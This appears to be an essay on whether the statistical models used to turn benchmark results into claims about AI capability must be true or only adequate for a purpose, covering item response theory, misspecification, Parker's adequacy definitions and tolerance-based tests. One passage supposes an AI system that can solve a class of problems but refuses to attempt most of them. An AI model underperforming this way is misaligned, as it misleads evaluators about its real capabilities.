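# Adequacy versus truth as the standard for the statistical models used to evaluate AI capabilities

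## What is an evaluation model, and what would it mean for one to be true?

AI evaluation is the practice of giving AI systems tasks and inferring from the results what the systems can do. Much of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. A benchmark score measures only performance on that test, so an evaluator who wants to infer capability from it needs a statistical model, a set of mathematical assumptions about how the results were produced. Every such model simplifies and is therefore false in some respect. One can conclude that this discredits the inferences people draw from the model, or that a model only has to be good enough for its purpose. The second view requires someone to say what "good enough" means and how to check it.

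Researchers use the word "model" for both the thing being tested and the statistical model used to evaluate it, so the two need separate names. The *AI system* is the thing being tested, such as a language model together with its tools and settings. The *evaluation model* is the statistical model that links the test results to a claim about that system's capability.

### From 184 successes to a claim

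Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system 200 questions, with one attempt at each, and the system answers 184 correctly. Its score of 92% on those attempts is a matter of record and needs no statistics. Almost any other claim the evaluator might want to make goes beyond that record.

Even the modest claim that the system would score about the same on the same questions tomorrow goes beyond the 200 results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run may come out differently, and one run isn't enough to tell by how much. If the system always passes the same 184 questions and always fails the other 16, every rerun will give 184. If it has a 92% chance of passing each question, reruns will typically differ from the average by about four questions in either direction. The 200 results are consistent with both possibilities, so telling them apart requires either an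 assumption or repeated attempts at each question.

Most evaluators want to claim more than this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Either could be the *target quantity*, the number the evaluator wants to estimate, but they need different error bars. The textbook error bar (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions) suits generalized accuracy and is too wide for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two AI systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without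 differing significantly in generalized accuracy. An evaluator may therefore be justified in claiming that system A beat system B on a set of 200 questions, but not that A is better at the subject those questions came from.

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) make the general point that benchmark scores are inferences about capability, though people present them as direct measurements, and that each inference presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable.

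### The two commonest evaluation models

Classical test theory dates from the early twentieth century and treats a score as a true value plus noise:

observed score = true score + random error

The error averages zero over repeated equivalent tests and is uncorrelated with the true score. Given those assumptions, the evaluator estimates the true score by taking the average. In the example, the estimate is 0.92, and the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or about 0.019. Jo and Wilson observe that nearly all current AI evaluations work this way, mostly without naming the theory.

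An average counts every question equally. It therefore ignores, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the difference between a question that nearly every AI system gets right and one that sharply separates strong systems from weak ones. Item response theory, which grew out of the testing of people, keeps that information. It gives each AI system an ability and each item (a question or task) a difficulty. In the common two-parameter version each item also has a discrimination, and the chance of success is

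P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fits this formula to the results of 192 language models on safety benchmarks. It defines difficulty as the ability level at which a system passes the item half the time, and discrimination as how steeply the chance of passing changes around that level.

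Suppose the ability is 1.5, the difficulty 0.5 and the discrimination 1.2. The gap between ability and difficulty is 1.0, and multiplying it by the discrimination gives 1.2. Since σ(1.2) = 1 / (1 + 0.301), the evaluation model predicts about a 77% chance of success. For an item with a difficulty of 2.5, the gap is −1.0 and the chance falls to 23%. If both items had a discrimination of 2.4, the chances would be 92% and 8%.

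The units have no meaning outside the fit. Evaluators set them by convention, often so that abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 across the group of AI systems. An ability of 1.5 is then well above that group's average. Notation also varies. Jo and Wilson write the curve as σ(aθ − b), so their b is discrimination times difficulty, and the first item above would have b = 0.6 in their notation.

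Instead of setting the difficulties by hand, the evaluator can estimate them, along with the abilities, from the whole table of passes and fails. The estimates can differ from the question writers' own judgments. NIST applied a related class of evaluation model to the results of 22 language models. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions, it found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the AI systems.

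The average score and the item response model can also lead to different conclusions from the same results. Jo and Wilson applied both to seven open-source language models. The rankings generally agreed, but one language model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier.

### What truth would require

An evaluation model is true, in the strict sense, if some setting of its parameters gives every possible pattern of passes and fails the same probability as the process that produced the results. If no setting does this, statisticians call the model *misspecified*.

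An item response model with a single ability is true only if several strong conditions hold. Given the ability and item parameters, the attempts must be independent of each other. The chance of success must follow the logistic curve. One number must capture everything about the AI system that affects its success. If the claim is about more than the benchmark, the items must also be a fair sample from the population it covers.

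A language model's results on two items can be dependent even if it carries no memory from one question to the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that both items may depend on some further factor, so that success on one is still evidence about success on the other after the evaluator has accounted for ability. Writing questions in families makes this more likely. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and found that the usual methods can overcount the independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6 on adversarial benchmarks, which collect prompts meant to make a system misbehave. At the top of that range, 200 attempts would count as only about 36 independent ones, and the standard error in the example would grow from 1.9 to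 about 4.5 percentage points. The problem seems milder on other benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports strong remaining dependence in only a small share of item pairs on five of them.

The curve has a different problem, because the logistic formula predicts a near-zero chance of success for a weak enough system, even on a four-option multiple-choice question, where blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. For a system of ability −2 on the first item above, the formula predicts a 5% chance of success; with a floor of 25%, the chance is about 29%. Evaluators can add a guessing parameter to raise the floor, though the rest of the curve's shape remains an assumption. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) offers evidence that some items have such a floor in whatever language they appear.

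A single ability score hides strengths and weaknesses that vary separately. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that most benchmarks on one public leaderboard measured a similar property, while TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, measured something distinct. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between AI systems across eight benchmarks. These tested safety behaviour, though, where a system that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

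Benchmark authors seldom define a population of items, let alone draw from it at random. An AI system may also have seen the questions, and discussion of the answers, in its training data, a problem that human exams mostly avoid. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who receives the question paper before the exam. The score is then a poor guide to how the system would perform on questions it has never seen.

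Classical test theory asks for less, since it assumes no curve and no single ability. It does need its random error to be random. Jo and Wilson argue that for AI systems much of it is systematic: the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the preceding context all shift scores in a consistent direction. Their amended equation reads, in words,

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

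and they allow for further terms. An evaluator who tries one wording of each question cannot tell the effect of wording from the true score. Interestingly, Jo and Wilson are relaxed about the independence of errors across questions, which they think AI systems typically satisfy. They locate the dependence in the benchmarks, where the same few people or the same pipeline phrase all the questions.

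### Sampling error and discrepancy

*Sampling error* comes from having finitely many tasks and attempts. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, as *An Anatomy of Error* (MESA Press, 1994), a short memo on psychological measurement, explains. With 20,000 questions instead of 200, the standard error in the example would fall from 1.9 percentage points to 0.19.

A *discrepancy* is a difference between the evaluation model and the process that produced the results, and more data does not remove it. Lubbe (2025), in *Advantages of Using Unweighted Approximation Error Measures for Model Fit Assessment*, makes the same distinction in different terms: estimation error is random and depends on the sample, whereas approximation error is fixed. Suppose the AI system met many of the benchmark's questions in training and would answer only 85% of fresh ones correctly. Testing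 it on 20,000 questions with the same share of familiar ones might give a 95% interval of 91.6% to 92.4%, a tenth as wide as the interval from 200 questions. A reader who judged this interval only by its width would trust it, even though it excludes 85%.

It is less obvious what a misspecified evaluation model estimates. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the standard answer for maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. If the model does not contain the process that produced the data, no true parameter value exists. Under suitable conditions, the estimate still converges, as data accumulate, on the value that brings the model closest to the real process. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over outcomes from the real process, of the logarithm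 of the ratio between an outcome's probability under that process and its probability under the model. The divergence is zero only when the two agree completely. Statisticians call the parameter value that minimises it the pseudo-true value, though *best-fitting false value* would be a plainer name.

Suppose three quarters of a benchmark's tasks are routine and an AI system passes 99% of them, while the rest are hard and it passes 71%. An evaluation model that assigns every task the same success rate is misspecified. As tasks accumulate, its estimate approaches 0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 71% = 92%, which isn't the success rate for either kind of task. That is still the right rate for predicting how many tasks the system will pass in a similar mixture, but it overestimates the system's success rate on hard tasks alone by 21 percentage points.

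### Frequentist and Bayesian methods

In frequentist methods, the target quantity is a fixed, unknown number, and "probability" means how often something happens in the long run. A frequentist therefore does not attach a probability to the claim that the system's success rate exceeds 90%. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure with a long-run guarantee. If the evaluation were repeated many times with fresh questions, and an interval computed by the same rule each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the target quantity, provided the assumptions hold. For 184 successes in 200 attempts, the simplest rule (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives an interval from about 88% to 96%.

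Bayesian methods use probability to express uncertainty about the target quantity itself. The evaluator starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible success rates before seeing the results. For each possible rate, the evaluator multiplies the prior by the probability that the evaluation model gives to the observed results at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. With a flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, 184 successes in 200 attempts give a 95% *credible interval* from about 87% to 95%. The evaluator may say that the success rate lies in that range with 95% probability, given the evaluation model, the prior and the data.

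The two intervals are nearly identical, and both assume that the 200 attempts are independent, that they have one overall success rate, and that the questions fairly represent the population of interest. The frequentist guarantee holds if these assumptions hold, and the Bayesian probability is conditional on them. There are good reasons to doubt each assumption for AI systems. If every evaluation model is false, what standard should it meet?

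## Must an evaluation model be true, or only adequate for its purpose?

The statistician George Box (1979) gave the best-known answer when he wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. He first said this in April 1978 at a US Army Research Office conference on robustness in statistics, according to *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), a blog post from the software company SAS.

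Box advised model builders to start with a simple, tentative model, analyse the data with it, study the residuals (the differences between the data and the model's predictions) and revise the model, because nobody can allow for every contingency in advance. He argued that no model is true if "true" means the whole truth, and that the only interesting question is whether a model is "illuminating and useful". In a 1987 textbook, he and Norman Draper asked how wrong a model has to be before it stops being useful.

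Some statisticians think the remark that all models are wrong misses the point. David Cox objected in 1995 that just saying this doesn't help, because the word "model" already implies simplification. Thad Tarpey reversed the slogan in a 2009 talk. In the abstract, which appears in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (2012) on Andrew Gelman's blog, he described a model as a means of extracting information from data and promised examples of "correct models that are not true models".

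### True conclusions from false models

In *More Auditing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) argues that a statistical model simplifies both the process under study and the source of the data, but that neither fact rules out "the use of these false models to find out true things". She even claims that no useful model is true, because one that reproduced every detail would be too complex to learn anything from. A model only has to be adequate for a problem, meaning that people can use it to find true or approximately true solutions. In statistical inference, it must also let them assess how well the data have tested a proposed solution, so the error rates they calculate from the model must be close to the real ones. If an evaluator's 95% intervals contain the target quantity 94% of the time, the model's falsity has done little harm, but if they contain it 60% of the time,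 the model is inadequate for calculating intervals.

Mayo cites the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1952 account of an attempt to model how insect larvae spread over a field. The first model used the Poisson distribution, which assumes that each larva arrives independently. But moths lay their eggs in batches and the larvae crawl slowly, so where there is one larva there are probably more. The model fit the data badly. Neyman devised a new distribution that allowed for clusters. He knew that it was also false and that some questions would need a far more complex one, but it explained why the first model had failed and was good enough for the pest-control problem. Benchmark questions written in families raise the same difficulty, and an evaluation model that allows for the families may be adequate even if it describes them crudely.

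So a model's truth does not determine whether a conclusion drawn from it is true. The evaluation model that gave routine and hard tasks a single success rate of 92% was false, yet it led to a true conclusion about similar mixtures of tasks and a false one about hard tasks alone. A true model can also produce a false conclusion, since one 95% interval in twenty misses the target quantity even when every assumption holds. An evaluator also does not have to believe a model to use it, as the statistician Christian Hennig points out about frequentist models in particular.

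### Parker's two definitions

The philosopher of science Parker (2020) gives the most detailed account of adequacy in *Model Evaluation*. Her examples are mostly scientific models such as climate simulations, but she says that much of the analysis also applies to data modelling. She thinks scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Testing whether it is true is usually misguided, in her view, since scientists usually know from the start that it isn't. It can also be harmful, because people who believe they have confirmed a model may trust its other results, including ones that its simplifications make unreliable.

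A purpose, for Parker, is a goal, such as predicting, explaining or teaching something. It can include conditions on how the user reaches the goal, for instance that a prediction be right for roughly the right reasons. She gives two definitions of adequacy:

- A model M is adequate for purpose P in a single instance of use if, and only if, its use on that occasion "results in the achievement of purpose P".
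- M is adequate for P in a type of use, C, if and only if, in uses of that type, "purpose P is very likely to be achieved".

Under the single-instance definition, a model can be adequate by luck. Suppose an evaluator fits an item response model once, to find out which of two AI systems is better at chemistry, and picks the right one. The evaluation model was adequate in that instance, even if the same procedure would usually pick the wrong system. The definition for a type of use requires reliability, which an organisation needs if it plans to evaluate every new system the same way. The required probability of success can depend on how much the purpose matters. Parker also notes that a model can be adequate for a type of use that has never occurred, because the definition concerns what would happen if it did.

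A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many purposes can be achieved to different degrees. Parker therefore defines fitness as a matter of degree, so that a model is fitter for a purpose if it is adequate for a more demanding version of that purpose. For estimating success rates, an evaluation model that is reliably accurate to within 3 percentage points is fitter than one that is reliably accurate only to within 10.

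### Why the purpose alone does not settle adequacy

People often say that whether a model is good enough depends on what it is for. Parker argues that it also depends jointly on the target the model represents, the user, the methodology and the background circumstances. She gives examples of models that fail for reasons other than a poor match with the target. Vibrations in the room can disrupt a sensitive physical model used for teaching. Very accurate equations can be too complex for their users to see the explanation in them. A simplification in a forecasting model can amplify the errors that a particular method makes in estimating the starting conditions, though the model would forecast well with a different method.

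Similar failures can occur in AI evaluation. An item response model may produce ability estimates that are useful to a statistician but mislead an official who reads an ability of 1.5 as a score. The model may work when each task gets ten attempts but fail when each gets one. It may fit this year's AI systems but not next year's if developers start training on tasks similar to those in the evaluation.

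A more realistic model is not always better. A model that estimates twelve abilities for each AI system might describe the systems more faithfully than a model that estimates one, but with only 200 results per system, its estimates could be too noisy to use.

### How checking adequacy differs from checking accuracy

Parker lists four ways in which assessing adequacy differs from assessing how accurately a model represents its target.

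Someone judging whether a model is adequate for its purpose has to consider the users, methods and circumstances as well as the model's fit, but can ignore any part of the fit that doesn't matter for that purpose. To judge accuracy, they might well use an overall measure of fit.

Evaluators also have to judge a statistical model's adequacy as a whole, because its errors can cancel out. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly fails some correct answers, which lowers an AI system's score by three points, while leaked questions raise it by three. The estimated success rate is right, although two of the assumptions behind it are wrong. If an evaluator fixes only the grader, the estimate will be three points too high.

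For the same reason, the hypothesis that a model is adequate doesn't by itself imply how well each part should fit. An accurate model should fit every observation closely, but an adequate one may have small errors throughout or large errors that offset each other. The assessor needs a hypothesis about which kind of error the model has before predicting how a test of one part will turn out.

Finally, an accurate model should fit good observations in any test setting, while one that is only adequate may do well in its intended use and worse after a small change of method. For example, an evaluation model that predicts success rates well when every AI system has the same tools and time limit may predict them badly when developers choose their own.

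Assessors can look at how the model was built, how its components perform, and how the whole performs in a sample of the intended uses. Parker calls the last of these direct testing, which is often impossible or undesirable. Directly testing a computer model of how radioactive material spreads from a nuclear reactor, for example, would require a breach. Scientists can test such a model indirectly, on the spread of other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is weak evidence about a reactor surrounded by hills. Assessors have no agreed rule for combining all this evidence. Parker observes that one team judged its model of the Rhine delta fit for purpose after checking a series of questions, but did not explain why good answers to those questions were enough.

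### One evaluation model for ranking and for a danger threshold

Two of Parker's examples have purposes that also arise in AI evaluation. The Rhine delta team wanted to rank water policies, and the developers of a storm-surge model wanted to predict whether the sea would exceed hazardous levels. Similarly, an evaluator might want to rank AI systems or decide whether one has crossed a danger threshold. The same evaluation model can be adequate for ranking systems but inadequate for deciding whether one has crossed the threshold.

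Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any AI system that would succeed on at least 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. Running those tasks is too risky, so the evaluator tests three systems on safer ones and fits an item response model, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)). The systems have abilities (θ) of 2, 1 and 0, and the safer tasks have a discrimination (a) of 1.2. Experts correctly put the difficulty (b) of the dangerous tasks at 3. The evaluator assumes that the dangerous tasks also have a discrimination of 1.2, but it is actually 0.6, so success on them rises less steeply with ability.

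| AI system | Ability | Predicted success on dangerous tasks | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | σ(−1.2) = 23% | σ(−0.6) = 35% |
| B | 1 | σ(−2.4) = 8% | σ(−1.2) = 23% |
| C | 0 | σ(−3.6) = 3% | σ(−1.8) = 14% |

The predicted order is correct, and any positive discrimination would give the same order, because the chance of success then always rises with ability. The threshold decision is wrong for system B, which goes without safeguards because its predicted success is 8% when the real figure is 23%. More testing on the safer tasks would measure B's ability more precisely but would not correct this error.

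Whether the evaluation model is adequate also depends on the system being evaluated. If C's developer had trained it specially in the dangerous subject, a single ability would no longer describe it, and the ranking could fail too. For a system with an ability of −3, the predicted rate would be about 0.1% and the actual rate about 3%. Both are far below 20%, so the same false model would lead to the right decision.

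### Does extrapolation need the right mechanism?

The example also supports requiring a model to be true. The evaluator went wrong by extrapolating to untested tasks, and a model that fits the tested tasks closely may still predict results on the others poorly. One would expect a model of the process that actually produces success and failure to predict them better.

Two curves can fit the same results almost equally well and still give very different predictions for very hard tasks. Suppose one evaluator uses the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1.7, and another uses the cumulative normal curve, the S-shaped curve derived from the bell-shaped distribution. Their predictions differ by less than one percentage point at every level of difficulty, so it would take thousands of results to tell them apart. But for a task whose difficulty exceeds the system's ability by 4, the logistic curve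 gives a chance of success of about 1 in 900, and the normal curve about 1 in 32,000. An evaluator estimating a benchmark average can use either curve, but the choice matters to someone worried about an AI system that will make a million attempts at a very hard task.

Mayo recounts a more extreme case from the econometrician Aris Spanos. A straight-line model with one undisclosed variable accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the US population between 1955 and 1989. But both the population and the variable had been rising over time, which violated the model's assumptions and made the estimated correlation meaningless. A standard correction, which allows each error to depend on the previous one, did not solve the problem, and the corrected model's predictions beyond the data were unreliable.

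A defender of adequacy can accept all of this, because extrapolation is a purpose and these models are inadequate for it. Parker thinks that when a model succeeds across a wide range of uses, the more plausible explanation is that its properties systematically help it succeed, rather than luck. For example, a storm-surge model may succeed partly because it represents the physical processes accurately enough. On this view, knowledge of the mechanism is evidence of adequacy, and the model only has to get right the parts of the mechanism that affect the answer.

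I find that reply convincing as a matter of definition, but it concedes a good deal in practice.

When nobody can run the tasks, knowledge of how AI systems succeed and fail may be the only good evidence that a statistical model is adequate. An evaluator without that knowledge has no grounds for calling the model adequate. Requiring the model to be true would not help either, because both curves are false and the evaluator cannot tell from the available results which is more accurate in the tail.

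An evaluator can still use a model for a less demanding purpose. The philosopher Joel Katzav proposed judging climate models by whether their results are real possibilities, roughly things that scientists have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose for which a model can be adequate. An evaluation model that cannot show that system B is below the threshold may still show that B could well be above it, which might be enough to justify further tests.

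### Can "adequate" excuse any model?

The statistician Mark van der Laan complains that his colleagues proudly quote Box's line while choosing convenient models that everyone agrees are false. Alteryx's *Essentially, all models are wrong, but some models are useful* reports his complaint and his view that statisticians should instead stop using the quotation, learn how their data arose and build realistic models. He objects especially to models with a fixed, limited set of parameters, and the usual item response models are of this kind.

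Some philosophers allow a great deal of falsehood. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that an acceptable theory need not even be empirically adequate, meaning that most or the most central of its claims about empirical phenomena are at least approximately correct. They say that someone who needs to cut bread should buy a bread knife, not a Swiss Army knife that costs more and cuts bread less well. But an evaluation model's job is usually to estimate an empirical quantity, so it has to get that quantity right, whatever else it gets wrong.

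The word "adequate" can excuse any model only if nobody says what the model is adequate for. Once an evaluator names a purpose, the claim of adequacy is a hypothesis that can turn out false, as it did for system B. Parker notes that engineers sometimes set requirements in advance, for example that a component's results differ from observed values by no more than 5%. That figure is a *tolerance*, the largest discrepancy acceptable for the purpose, and it presupposes a *discrepancy measure*, a rule that turns the discrepancy into a number. Mayo adds that failing to reject a model is no evidence of adequacy if no possible result would have led the evaluator to reject it. Van der Laan's complaint is fair against evaluators who skip these steps. The statistician Laurie Davies has gone further and formally defined when a model approximates data well enough.

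### Is there a fact about what an AI system can do?

Realists about capability, who think a capability is a real property of an AI system, worry instead that people can be wrong about it even when their evaluation model predicts test scores perfectly. For example, a system might be able to solve a class of problems but refuse to attempt most of them. An evaluation model fitted to its results could predict its next score to within a point, but an evaluator who concluded that the system lacks the capability would still be wrong.

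The worry is sound, but it is an objection to confusing two purposes. The evaluation model was adequate for predicting scores but not for estimating what the system can do. Parker explicitly allows accurate representation to be a purpose, so someone who wants to describe a real property can judge a model by how well it does that.

Target quantities that exist only inside the evaluation model complicate the question. A success rate on a defined population of tasks, under stated conditions, has a value whether or not anyone fits an item response model, but the ability θ is a parameter of that model. If the model is false, θ has no true value for the estimate to approach, only the value that best fits the data under the false model. A realist who thinks ability is more than a summary of test results must therefore say what it is independently of the formula. Otherwise, an evaluator can check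 a claim such as "the system's ability is 1.5" only through the predictions that follow from it.

### When the people who produce the data do not know its uses

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, extend the adequacy standard from scientific models to data. A data model is a cleaned or otherwise processed version of data, such as a global temperature record compiled from many local ones. They argue that people should judge a data model by its adequacy for particular purposes rather than by how closely it mirrors the world, although it can be closer to or further from the true value of what it represents. The same data may serve several purposes. For example, wind affects how much rain a gauge collects, so its readings carry information about wind speed as well as rainfall.

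The table of passes and fails from an AI evaluation is a data model in this sense, because somebody has decided how to score partial answers, which failed runs to discard, and what to do when a system runs out of time.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the people who generate data are often not the people who use it, which can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good tool for evaluating data. Her case comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of genetic data from communities of microbes. She also proposes separating three meanings of "data model".

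The problem could easily arise with benchmarks. A benchmark's designers may count every run that exceeds an hour as a failure. That rule suits a company choosing an assistant that has to work quickly, but it misleads a safety researcher who wants to know what the system could do in a day. The designers cannot plan the table of results for purposes they haven't heard of, and the researcher may not know about the time limit. Microbiome researchers have similar trouble. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) surveyed over 700 of them and found that difficulties with metadata (the records that describe the data) and with processing impeded many who wanted to reuse data.

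The adequacy view can partly answer this objection. Bokulich and Parker discuss the reuse of data, and hold that a dataset's history of processing and repurposing is relevant to its evaluation. Since adequacy is always relative to a type of use, the table can be adequate for the company and inadequate for the researcher. The definition is therefore consistent, but the researcher still cannot apply it without knowing how the authors treated slow runs. Authors who publish the results of every attempt, with the running times and scoring rules, let others judge adequacy for their own purposes.

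Where they cannot do this, general accuracy becomes more valuable. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright allow that broadly accurate theories would make sense for someone who wanted to predict many kinds of facts without ever considering which theory to use. They compare this to driving hundreds of miles to a store that sells everything to avoid thinking about where to shop, which they consider extravagant. But broad accuracy may be worth the extra effort for a public benchmark whose results reach thousands of strangers.

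## How can adequacy be defined when the model is known to be wrong?

An evaluation model might predict that an AI system succeeds on 95% of easy tasks when the real rate is 92%. The prediction is false, but for many purposes an error of three percentage points will not matter. Statisticians have defined "close enough" in several ways, and this prediction qualifies under some definitions but not others.

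Many evaluators would begin with an ordinary significance test. They would assume that the 95% is true, observe n attempts, and calculate

z = (0.95 − observed rate) / √(0.95 × 0.05 / n)

The denominator is the standard error that the observed rate would have if the model were true. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator rejects the model if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With a real rate of 92%, the expected z is about 1.4 after 100 attempts and 4.4 after 1,000, so the evaluator will probably keep the model after 100 attempts and almost certainly reject it after 1,000. The gap is three points in both cases, but the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 0.7. For any nonzero gap, the expected z grows with the square root of n, so an evaluator with enough data will reject even a model that is only slightly wrong.

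In 1938, the statistician Joseph Berkson complained that if someone fits a normal curve to about 200,000 real observations of any physical quantity, a chi-squared test will reject the curve (recounted in Lindsay and Liu, 2009, *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*). Larger samples are supposed to be better, so if everyone already knows what a large sample would show, there seems to be no use in testing a small one.

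### Davies: simulated data should look like the real data

Laurie Davies defines adequacy without assuming that the model is true. In *On p-values*, Davies (2016) calls a model an adequate approximation to a dataset if typical data generated from the model look like that dataset. By "model" he means one fully specified distribution, such as "each attempt succeeds with probability 95%". The claim that each attempt succeeds with some fixed but unspecified probability describes a family of models, and one of them must be chosen before data can be simulated.

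Davies (2011), in *Approximation and Approximation Regions*, describes a test of adequacy in which the statistician generates 999 samples from the model, adds the real sample, and picks out the 950 most typical. The model is adequate if the real sample is among those 950. The statistician must first decide which features to compare, and in the example the obvious one is the number of successes. Simulated runs of 100 attempts with a 95% success rate nearly always have between 91 and 99 successes, so a real run with 92 looks typical. Simulated runs of 1,000 attempts usually have between 937 and 963, so a real run with 920 looks atypical.

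Repeating this for every member of a family gives what Davies calls an approximation region:

A(x) = {P in the family : x lies in E(P)}

Here x is the real data, and E(P) is the set of datasets that count as typical of P, chosen so that data generated from P fall in it with a fixed probability, such as 95%. If the only feature considered is the number of successes, 92 successes in 100 attempts give a region of success probabilities from about 85% to 96%, which includes a success probability of 95%. For 920 successes in 1,000 attempts, the region is about 90% to 93.5%, which excludes it.

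So far, these regions are the same as confidence intervals, but the two differ when the statistician compares more than one feature. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 easy tasks require the AI system to delete files. The system passes 902 of the 950 ordinary tasks (95%) and 18 of the 50 deletion tasks (36%), so its total is still 920. The first count is typical for success rates of roughly 93% to 96%, and the second is typical for rates of roughly 23% to 52%. No single rate makes both counts typical, so the approximation region is empty. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated from the total, still runs from about 90% to 94%, because statisticians derive its formula by assuming that some single rate is the true one.

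Davies's own example uses measurements of copper in drinking water. He compared the data with normal distributions on four features: the mean, the spread, the most extreme value and the overall shape. The 90% approximation region for the mean ran from 1.945 to 2.087 milligrams per litre, wider than the standard 90% confidence interval of 1.978 to 2.054. He then lowered the smallest reading, originally 1.7. At 1.267 the region had shrunk to a single point, and if the reading is low enough the region is empty. Someone who mistook the region for a confidence interval would take the single point to mean a perfectly precise measurement, but for Davies a small region means only that few normal distributions resemble the data. In *Statistics*, Davies (2024) goes further, arguing that confidence regions are meaningless for real data because such data have no true parameter values, though he allows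 that a physical constant might have one.

The definition requires a numerical account of "look like" and a model that can generate data. Davies admits that the numerical account is sometimes hard to supply, just as people can recognise a dog without being able to define one mathematically. The bigger difficulty for an evaluator is that whether a model is adequate still depends on the sample size. As in the ordinary test, the 95% model is adequate for 100 attempts and inadequate for 1,000. This does not trouble Davies, because he wants an approximation to the data at hand, but an evaluator who plans to use the same model next year wants to know how large its error is.

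### Distance: the real process should lie within a tolerance

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann answered Berkson in 1954 by changing the hypothesis. According to Lindsay and Liu, they wanted to separate statistical significance from practical significance, so they drew a zone around the model and asked whether the real process lies inside it:

d(τ, M) ≤ c

Here τ is the process that produced the results, M is the model, d is a discrepancy measure and c is the tolerance. If M has adjustable parameters, d measures the distance from τ to the closest member of M.

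Suppose the evaluator judges the 95% model by how far its success rate is from the real one, and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. The model is then adequate if the real rate is at least 90%. It is adequate in the example regardless of the number of attempts, which affects only how well the evaluator can tell whether the model is adequate.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of adequacy. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the real rate and declares the model adequate only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so the risk of wrongly passing a model just outside the tolerance is about 5%. The table assumes an observed rate of exactly 92%.

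| Attempts | z | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalence test, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | Model not rejected | 87.5% to 96.5% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | Model rejected | 90.6% to 93.4% | Model adequate |

Extra attempts make the ordinary test more likely to reject the model, because they make it easier to detect that a gap exists. They also make it easier to show that the gap is small, so the equivalence test becomes more likely to accept the same model. If the real rate is 92%, the evaluator needs about 500 attempts for an even chance of showing adequacy.

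Hodges and Lehmann instead kept the model unless the data showed that the real process lay outside the zone. An evaluator who follows them will usually keep the 95% model after 100 attempts, even if the real rate is 88%. Keeping the model is therefore weak evidence that it is adequate. Mayo makes the same objection to tests that a bad model could easily pass.

In *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025) study how much harder it becomes to detect models outside the tolerance zone as the zone grows. If the real rate were 88%, an evaluator with no tolerance would need roughly 40 attempts for an even chance of rejecting the 95% model, while one with a 5-point tolerance would need roughly 600. Kania and colleagues also prove that the classical chi-squared statistic is not the best one for tests of this kind.

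Tamás Rudas, Clifford Clogg and Bruce Lindsay proposed a different distance in 1994, the mixture index of fit. It is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to blame on something other than the model. Formally, it is the smallest π for which

τ = (1 − π)P + πQ

where P is a member of the model and Q can be any distribution at all. In the example the index is 3.2%. The 95% model could describe 96.8% of the attempts if the remaining 3.2% always failed, perhaps because a tool was broken. Out of 1,000 attempts with 920 successes, removing 32 failures leaves 920 successes in 968 attempts, or 95%.

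This index is easy to interpret, but it treats errors in opposite directions very differently. If the real rate were 98%, also three points from the prediction, the index would be 60%. The model predicts one failure in every 20 attempts, so with only 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, it could account for at most 400 attempts. The other 600 would have to come from something that always succeeds. *On approximate validation of models* (Del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a model spreads its values evenly between 0 and 1. If the real values have a slightly wider range, the data are a lightly contaminated version of the model, but no amount of contamination can explain a slightly narrower range, because contamination only adds data.

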